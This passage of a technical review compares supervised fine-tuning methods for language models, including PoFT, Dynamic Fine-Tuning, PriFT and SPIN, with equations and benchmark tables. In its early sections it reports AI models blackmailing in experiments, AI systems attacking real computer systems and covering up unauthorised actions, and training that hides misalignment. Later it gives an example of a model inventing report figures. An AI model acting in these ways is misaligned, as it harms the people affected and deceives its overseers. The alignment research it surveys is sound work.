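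Each draft and its rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite meant to be the better answer. The team could have used these pairs for DPO, but SFT used only the rewrites. The preferences came from the constitution, which people wrote, and from Claude. Both Claude and the model being trained, Claude Sonnet 4, had already gone through preference training, so the experiment falls well outside the strict reading of "instruction data only". It is good evidence that SFT can transmit values that someone has already worked out and written into the answers, but it offers little guidance on what a team could achieve with a purely pre-trained model and no aligned model to help.

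Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution without demonstrations. They trained on documents that discuss it, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents worked better than the same content turned into questions and answers on tests of the model's knowledge of the constitution. They attribute this to models usually learning facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teach them how to use those facts. The benefits lasted when they then applied reinforcement learning on harmlessness. They stress that none of these methods replaces good reinforcement learning.

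Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful view from the same company. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey stated that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

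Both accounts describe poor generalisation. Kutasov and colleagues found it whenever the training data closely resembled the test, and they warn that such training can hide misalignment without reducing it. The accounts disagree about how reliably better data fix the problem. The advice dataset provides the strongest evidence for demonstrations, but its results come from three kinds of honeypot and an automated audit, on mid-sized and small Claude models. Lindsey's general judgement draws on wider experience with newer models, but not on a controlled comparison of datasets. A team should expect demonstrations of values to carry over to some new situations, but should not assume they carry over to all.

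Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods and data to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents could choose methods other than SFT, and they worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. Lindsey's concern extends to situations that nobody thought to include in the data or the tests.

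## Changing how much each demonstration counts

A filter either keeps a demonstration or throws it away. A team can instead keep every demonstration and change how strongly each one, or each of its tokens, affects training. The SFT loss then becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})\Big],$$

with a weight $w_j \ge 0$ for each token. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. PoFT takes its weights from the probabilities of models that are already aligned, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning takes them from the model in training. Only PoFT can bring in preferences that the team's own model and data lack.

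### PoFT: comparing models instead of answers

*Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (PoFT; Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare two models on the same answer, rather than two answers under the same model as in DPO. A model's score for a demonstration is its average log-probability per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length, and makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers.

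Write $p$ for the exponential of the target model's score, which is its typical probability per token, and $r$ for the same quantity averaged over the aligned models. Both averages are geometric, and $r$ is a probability here, not a reward. The Bradley–Terry chance that the target model beats the aligned models on a demonstration is $p/(p+r)$. Fan and colleagues require the target model to win every time, which gives the loss

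$$L_{\text{PoFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \frac{p}{p+r}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(\log p - \log r)\big].$$

Raising $p$ lowers this loss for every demonstration, good or bad. The aligned models only affect how strongly each one pulls, as the gradient shows:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PoFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{r}{r+p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p\right].$$

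SFT with the same averaging has the gradient $-\nabla_\theta \log p$, so PoFT is SFT with a weight of $r/(r+p)$ on each demonstration. Suppose the target model has $p = 0.4$ on two demonstrations, and the aligned models assign them likelihoods of $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.1$. Their weights are then 0.6 and 0.2, so the first demonstration counts three times as much as the second, whereas SFT would weight them equally.

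The weight depends on the ratio of $r$ to $p$, so it changes during training. Garbled text is unlikely under every model, so it might start with $p = r = 0.01$ and a weight of 0.5, which is hardly a penalty. Once the target model has memorised enough of the text to raise $p$ to 0.5, with $r$ still at 0.01, the weight is only 0.02. PoFT should therefore help most when training runs long enough for a model to memorise its bad examples. The weight never becomes negative, so PoFT does not push down the probability of a bad demonstration.

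Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of quality. Aligned models give high probability to conventional answers, so an expert's correct but unusual answer can receive a low weight.

### PoFT against plain SFT

Fan and colleagues trained two open models on three public datasets, whose answers come mostly from OpenAI's models. They averaged the scores of three aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yi-6B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-sft-full. The table gives Open LLM Leaderboard results after the last epoch of training. The leaderboard averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

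| Dataset | Model | SFT | PoFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Mistral-7B | 63.26 | 63.74 | 0.48 |
| UltraChat | Llama-3-8B | 65.71 | 65.90 | 0.19 |
| ShareGPT | Mistral-7B | 63.67 | 64.08 | 0.41 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-3-8B | 65.44 | 65.66 | 0.22 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 |
| OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B | 63.06 | 65.23 | 2.17 |

The gains on UltraChat and ShareGPT are under half a point. The aligned models' scores for these two datasets lie close together, so the weights hardly differ and PoFT behaves much like SFT. Their scores for OpenHermes are more spread out, so the weights vary more.

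These tests measure knowledge more than preferences. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, PoFT raised Mistral-7B's score from 5.09 to 5.93 with OpenHermes, and by 0.2 or less with the other two datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. PoFT's best win rate was 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for SFT on the same data. Adding a DPO stage after PoFT raised the rate to nearly 28%.

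The noise experiments fit the pattern the gradient predicts. Fan and colleagues made 50,000 corrupted examples from OpenHermes by pairing prompts with random answers and inserting, deleting or altering characters. Adding these to the training data widened PoFT's lead over SFT. SFT's scores fell sharply in later epochs, while PoFT's stayed stable. Results were similar over ten epochs on Alpaca and on Dolly, two datasets of limited quality, where both methods' scores fell at first but only PoFT's recovered.

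They also tried reversing the comparison for examples they knew to be corrupt, so that training lowered the probability the target model assigned to them. This made training more stable over many epochs, but it requires a label for each bad demonstration.

Filtering the data worked better than weighting it with PoFT. With Mistral-7B and OpenHermes, plain SFT scored 64.31 on data filtered by DEITA and 64.71 on data filtered by IFD, which measures how hard an answer is for a model to produce. PoFT on the full dataset scored 63.52. Using PoFT on the filtered data added only about 0.2 points. These results favor filtering noisy data first and using PoFT for a small additional gain.

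Aligned models can also write new answers instead of weighting the existing ones. Fan and colleagues had each judge model rewrite the OpenHermes answers, then ran SFT on the results. The scores were 63.16 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 62.30 with Zephyr and 60.18 with Yi. PoFT scored higher than all three, though only slightly higher than the score with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers.

PoFT needs no preference pairs, but the models it uses as judges can bring in preferences from their own training. Meta used preference training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so PoFT with this judge does not strictly use instruction data only. Zephyr-7B-sft-full is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, with no preference training of its own. On OpenHermes, PoFT scored 64.29 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the only judge and 64.18 with Zephyr. This small difference suggests that most of the gain comes from detecting poor data.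 The difference could be larger on tests of style or harmlessness, and Zephyr may have learned some preferences indirectly, because ChatGPT wrote UltraChat's answers.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning: the SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Dynamic Fine-Tuning uses no second model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at it by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a model samples an answer $y$, receives a reward $R$ and updates its parameters along $R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is called a policy gradient. SFT does not sample, but its gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ can take the same form:

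$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,W(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here the reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The other factor, the weight $W(y) = 1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, grows as the demonstration becomes less likely. It is 2 when the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.5, and 100 when the probability is 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes SFT unstable and prone to overfitting on rare answers.

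Multiplying by the probability cancels the weight. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so Wu and colleagues apply the correction to each token:

$$L_{\text{Dynamic}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operator sg treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the update follows the gradient of each token's probability, whereas SFT follows the gradient of its log-probability. The change takes one line of code.

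The $1/\pi$ weight makes the problem with SFT look worse than it is. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) study essentially the same loss as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They calculate the size of each method's gradient with respect to the correct token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. If the model gives the token probability $q$, the gradient has size $1-q$ under SFT and $q(1-q)$ under Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

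| Probability of the correct token | Push from SFT | Push from Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The push from SFT never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token. SFT pushes hardest on tokens the model would not have predicted. Dynamic Fine-Tuning barely pushes on those tokens and pushes hardest on ones that are already plausible under the model.

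Dynamic Fine-Tuning works well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 31.6%. The other four models also did better with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1%. Weighting each answer by its overall probability, instead of weighting tokens, left the 1.5B model's five-benchmark average almost unchanged at 15.8%.

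Li and colleagues did nearly as well with a simpler method, which keeps the SFT loss but skips every token with a probability below 0.2. In their own runs with the same model, this averaged 32.0%, against 32.8% for Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 17.0% for SFT. For a model that already knows a lot of mathematics, the unlikely tokens in a solution seem to act mostly as noise. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after training were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which have little to do with whether a solution is right.

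### Where Dynamic Fine-Tuning fails

A surprising token can also carry what the model needs to learn. Wu and colleagues report one such failure on factual questions, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found others in medicine and programming in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The table shows average accuracy, except for the puzzles, where it shows the share of exact matches.

| Task and model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Reported by |
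|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Programming, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3% | 26.4% | 19.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Puzzles made of text characters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

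Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a model has learned about a task before fine-tuning, which they measure by the average probability it gives to the tokens in the training answers. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medicine and below 0.1 for the puzzles. Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat SFT on mathematics, roughly tied with it on medicine and failed on the puzzles. It also lost to SFT on instructions in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A team can take the same measurement on its own demonstrations before choosing a loss, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently mistaken model can still score high.

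More data can change which method does better. In Zhu and colleagues' medical tests, Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored lower than SFT with 10,000 and 30,000 examples but higher with 100,000 (38.1% against 35.7%). *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in controlled tests on synthetic data: Dynamic Fine-Tuning had a smaller gap between training and test performance but a limited ability to fit very complex examples.

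Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability to drift. As the model grows confident about some demonstrations, the weights on those demonstrations rise, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. They add a penalty of $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to keep the model close to its starting point. With 10,000 medical examples, the penalty raised accuracy from 29.2% to 42.0%, although the same kind of penalty made plain SFT worse. It requires a second model in memory, which increased memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes and reached 39.5% accuracy.

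### Taking the weights from the starting model

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) removes the feedback by computing the weights only once, from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT. Its PriFT-prob version uses the same weighting formula as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Computing the weights takes one extra pass through the data, or about 17% more computation when training for two epochs. Storing one number per token then avoids holding two models in memory.

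To observe the feedback, the researchers sorted tokens from 64 held-out answers into five groups by their initial probability. During Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the probabilities of tokens in the top groups rose almost to one, while those in the bottom groups fell towards zero. Freezing a copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples worked much worse than freezing the original, so fixed weights were not enough by themselves.

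The effect is clearest in the variety of a model's solutions. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each math problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 35.9% | 53.9% |
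| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but reduced the number it could solve at all. This loss of variety matters if reinforcement learning follows, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce. After reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model first trained with plain SFT overtook the one first trained with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, by 42.7% to 39.6%. The PriFT-prob model reached 46.2%.

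PriFT gained little when a larger mathematics model supplied the token weights for training a smaller one. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues suggest that a model's own starting version is the best guide to which tokens it can learn without damage. PoFT's weights instead estimate whether an answer is good, which an outside model may do better. PriFT's experiments cover mathematics, programming and medicine, but do not test preferences.

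### What weighting does to preferences

A simple calculation shows how these losses could affect preferences. Return to the experts who answer well 70% of the time and badly 30% of the time, and suppose that each answer is a single token. Let the model that supplies the weights give one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.1. With unlimited data, each loss is lowest when the trained model gives the good answer the following share of the time:

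| Loss | Weighting model favours the good answer | Weighting model favours the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (no weights) | 70% | 70% |
| PoFT | 77% | 45% |
| PriFT-prob | 93% | 28% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning (weights from the model in training) | 100% | 100% |

PriFT-prob has fixed weights, so it acts like the filter described earlier. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability in the data times its probability under the starting model, which gives a ratio of $0.7\times0.6$ to $0.3\times0.1$. PoFT moves in the same direction but not as far, because its weights fall as the model learns an answer.

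Dynamic Fine-Tuning maximises $0.7\,\pi(\text{good}) + 0.3\,\pi(\text{bad})$, which is highest when the model always gives the more common answer. This removes the main fault of SFT described at the start, that a model reproduces its experts' mistakes as often as they make them. But if 70% of the experts had answered badly, the loss would be lowest when the model answered badly every time. A model that begins far from the common answer will also move towards it slowly, because the gradient on unlikely tokens is small. This explains how training can fail on the puzzles even though the loss has the right optimum.

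Li and colleagues directly tested SFT against their version of Dynamic Fine-Tuning on general instructions. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with each method on about 140,000 examples and compared the two on AlpacaEval 2. After correction for answer length, the judge preferred the Dynamic Fine-Tuning model in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

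The trend fits their account, since larger models know more before training. However, they also cut the learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ for the smallest model to $10^{-6}$ for the largest and reduced the batch size, so scale may not be the only cause. The answers came largely from aligned models, so the typical answer was probably good. A 57.5% win rate under these conditions suggests a modest benefit for a strong model with clean data and gives teams with small models a reason to stay with SFT.

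### SFT as implicit reward learning

PoFT and Dynamic Fine-Tuning change the weights given to training data but don't explain what SFT optimises. The derivation by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, treats SFT as a search for an implicit reward, and a different choice at one step of the derivation leads to different weights.

The derivation treats imitation as matching distributions. Let $\mu_\pi$ describe how often the model produces each pair of partial text and next token, and let $\mu_E$ describe the same for the expert. Training minimises the sum of $D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)$, which measures the gap between the model and the expert, and the KL penalty from RLHF, which keeps the model close to the reference model.

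Here $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the KL divergence. Every $f$-divergence can also take the form of a maximum over scoring functions. Substituting this form, and then exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum, turns the objective into

$$-\min_r\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big] + \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big],$$

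where $r$ is now a reward function and $f^*$, the convex conjugate of $f$, depends on the chosen divergence. The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective, so its solution has the closed form that DPO uses. Call the value of that solution $V_0$. The reward of a whole answer is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + V_0 - V_{\text{end}},$$

with $V_{\text{end}}$ a constant for the end of the answer.

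The last step is to choose total variation as the divergence, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. Its conjugate is $f^*(t) = t$, so the expression in square brackets becomes $-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r] + V_0$. The two $V_0$ terms cancel, and what remains is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\beta\log\pi(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] - V_{\text{end}}.$$

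The first term is the SFT objective. The second is what remains of the KL penalty, and it doesn't affect the gradient because it is constant for a fixed demonstration. In RLHF, the penalty averages over answers from the current model, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference model. In DPO, the reference probabilities are inside the sigmoid, where they change the weight of each update. SFT has neither way of limiting how far the model moves. The smaller learning rate mentioned earlier is an indirect substitute that helps mainly after a later DPO stage. By itself, it improved the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 5.8% to 6.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.7% to 6.7% for Mistral-7B.

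For total variation, $f^*(t) = t$ only when $t$ lies between −½ and ½, and $f^*(t)$ is infinite elsewhere. The equivalence in the derivation is therefore exact only while the implicit reward stays within those limits, and nothing in SFT keeps it there.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that the implicit reward tracks preferences. During SFT, they measured the DPO loss on preference-labeled pairs of answers from AlpacaEval 2, without training on them. Versions of the model with a lower loss tended to have higher win rates. This correlation comes from one line of training, and general improvement in the model could also produce it.

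### Losses with a built-in brake

Other divergences keep the reference model in the gradient. The formulas here omit the value terms and use $u$ for the log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence leads to maximising $u - u^2/4$, which gives a demonstration the weight $1 - u/2$. The squared Hellinger distance leads to maximising $1 - 1/(1+u)$, which gives the weight $1/(1+u)^2$.

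| Log-ratio $u$ of the demonstration | SFT weight | Pearson weight | Squared Hellinger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.06 |

Both losses reduce a demonstration's influence once the model has moved towards it, and the Pearson loss eventually pulls the model back. Unlike PoFT's weights, theirs depend on how far the model has moved and do not reflect whether the demonstration was worth learning.

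The Pearson and squared Hellinger losses did slightly worse than SFT when used in its place. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.1% with Pearson and 4.8% with squared Hellinger, against 6.3% with SFT. After DPO, both alternatives scored higher than SFT, though by less than a point for this model. Losses from the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences were numerically unstable and reached values in the tens of millions. These results give no reason to replace the SFT loss with Pearson or squared Hellinger if training stops after this stage.

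## Training the model to prefer demonstrations over its own answers

Filters and weights change how much each demonstration counts, but they provide no information about the answers the model would have written instead, and the SFT loss does not rank those answers. Sampling from the model reveals some of its bad answers, which training can then make less likely.

SPIN pairs each demonstration with an answer sampled from the model. It then trains on these pairs much as DPO would, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the sample as the rejected one.

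### Two players, one network

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) derives SPIN as a game. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ trained to score demonstrations above the model's own answers. The opponent is the model, which is trained to write answers that score as highly as demonstrations.

Let $\pi_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds and $p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of the demonstrations. The main player minimises

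$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The logistic loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, then flattens out once the gap is large. A linear loss, $\ell(z)=-z$, would also reward a wider gap, but it has no lower limit, so training could push the scores of samples down forever.

The opponent then looks for a model whose answers score highly and which stays close to $\pi_t$:

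$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward, $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and the previous round's model as the reference model. Its solution has the closed form that DPO uses, $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\exp(f/\lambda)$.

For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no language model that matches this solution. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only scores of the form $f=\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, which is the implicit reward. Substituting this into the closed form gives $\pi_t\cdot\pi_\theta/\pi_t=\pi_\theta$. The network that best separates demonstrations from samples is therefore also the opponent's best next model, and one training run updates both players. The loss becomes

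$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Because $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the demonstration as $y_w$ and the sample as $y_l$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a model that has already been through SFT.
2. Sample one answer to every prompt from the current model.
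3. Pair each sample with its demonstration and minimise $L_{\text{SPIN}}$, using a frozen copy of the current model as the reference.
4. Make the trained model the current one and return to step 2.

### The ideal update on two answers

A formula for the result of each round follows if training reaches the minimum of the loss. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. They form a pair with $a$ as the demonstration in proportion to $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and with $b$ as the demonstration in proportion to $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in score equals the log of the ratio between these two quantities. The ideal score of an answer is therefore $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$, plus a constant for the prompt. Setting this equal to $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ gives

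$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A appears in 60% of the demonstrations (odds of 1.5) and 20% of the model's answers (odds of 0.25). With $\lambda=2$, the new odds are the geometric mean of these, $\sqrt{0.25\times1.5}=0.61$, so the model gives A 38% of the time after one round and 49% after the next.

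In general, each round multiplies the distance between the model's log-odds and the data's by $1-1/\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Share of A at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

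Chen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for the first three rounds and $\lambda=5$ for the fourth. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the ideal update overshoots by more than the original error, and the swings grow from round to round. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that SPIN converges to the data, but only for $\lambda$ of at least 1.

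The actual runs did not swing like this, presumably because training stopped long before the minimum. Each round lasted two epochs, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ that later fell to $10^{-7}$. The theory therefore poorly describes what SPIN does in practice. A small $\lambda$ may even help, because a partial step towards an overshooting target exaggerates whatever separates the demonstrations from the samples. This is useful if they differ in quality, but harmful if they differ in something incidental, such as length or a stock opening.

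In theory, SPIN should end at the same optimum as SFT, where the model matches the data. Demonstrations and the model's samples are then interchangeable, and because $\ell$ is convex, no other model can bring the average loss below $\ell(0)=0.693$.

### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B after one epoch of SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They took the first exchange from 50,000 of these dialogues and ran four rounds of SPIN. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's samples, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. The paper calls the demonstrations human-annotated, but OpenAI's models wrote UltraChat. SPIN needs no preference labels to produce the negatives, since the model generates them itself, but the demonstrations indirectly reflect the preference data used to train OpenAI's models.

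The table gives the Open LLM Leaderboard average, then the scores on its six tests and on MT-Bench. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
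| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | – |

Gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the rise in the average, while scores on MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. MT-Bench is the only test here that measures open-ended answers, and Chen and colleagues don't report an MT-Bench score for a model given the same amount of extra SFT.

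In one example, a user asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration explains that the assistant has no access to the latest data and suggests official sources. The starting model invents "given material" that supposedly answers the question. After three rounds of training, the model has learned to open with the same disclaimer as the demonstration, but it then quotes growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% from a report it attributes to PwC.

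Two ablations support the design. Training for up to five epochs in the first round produced most of its gain in the first two and never matched the second round, so fresh samples mattered. Using more prompts also raised the leaderboard average after one epoch of the first round, from 59.55 with 14,000 prompts to 60.16 with 26,000 and 60.83 with 50,000.

Sampling takes less time than training. On eight A100 processors, each round needed about 1.5 hours to generate answers, then 4.3 hours of training in the first round and 8.6 hours in each later one. The four rounds took about 36 hours.

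### SPIN against well-trained SFT

If SPIN and SFT have the same optimum, any advantage must come from how training approaches it. SFT on finite data stops short of the optimum, and SPIN may get closer by lowering the probability of specific wrong answers that the SFT loss does not single out. SPIN could also gain from the exaggeration that a small $\lambda$ causes. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that RLHF works because checking an answer is simpler than producing one, but this helps less here because SPIN's scorer is the language model itself. SPIN's advantage may also arise because the starting model had too little SFT, or SFT with poor settings.

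To test this last possibility, Chen and colleagues gave their starting model another epoch of SFT on UltraChat, which lowered its average from 58.14 to 57.23. They also trained Mistral-7B themselves for three epochs, which gave averages of 59.04, 59.82 and 59.27. They conclude that SFT had reached its limit.

Other teams' results contradict this. Fan and colleagues' SFT baseline for PoFT, Mistral-7B trained on UltraChat, scored 63.26 on the same leaderboard, slightly above SPIN's 63.16 after four rounds. The two models share a pre-trained model, a data source and the six tests, but they differ in training settings and amount of data, and the testing software may differ too.

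Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues report an MMLU score of 60.92 for the starting checkpoint, but *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.90 for a model of the same name. Chen and colleagues note on SPIN's code page that the checkpoint's developers have replaced it since the experiments. A four-point change on one test moves a six-test average by about 0.7 points, so the 0.1-point difference between SPIN and Fan and colleagues' SFT is too small to show which is better. The comparison still suggests that SFT alone can produce most of SPIN's five-point gain.

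Part of SPIN's improvement seems to be recovery of ability the model lost during supervised fine-tuning. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B scored 37.68% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned version, Zephyr-7B-sft-full, scored 26.76% in Chen and colleagues' tests, so SPIN's 12-point gain in mathematics brought the model back to roughly Mistral-7B's original score.

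Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. Wang, Sun and colleagues ran SPIN on 50,000 examples for five rounds, starting from Zephyr-7B-sft-full, and averaged the scores from ten tests. The starting model scored 38.56, and SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third round. Further SFT reached 40.65 with the same 50,000 examples and 42.01 with all 200,000. SPIN therefore made somewhat better use of limited data, but a team with the full dataset would have done better with SFT.

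Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on newer models. They used 50,000 UltraChat examples, three rounds of each self-play method and five random seeds. The table shows the methods' average scores across ARC Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande. SPACE and SPIF are attempts to fix SPIN.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
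| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

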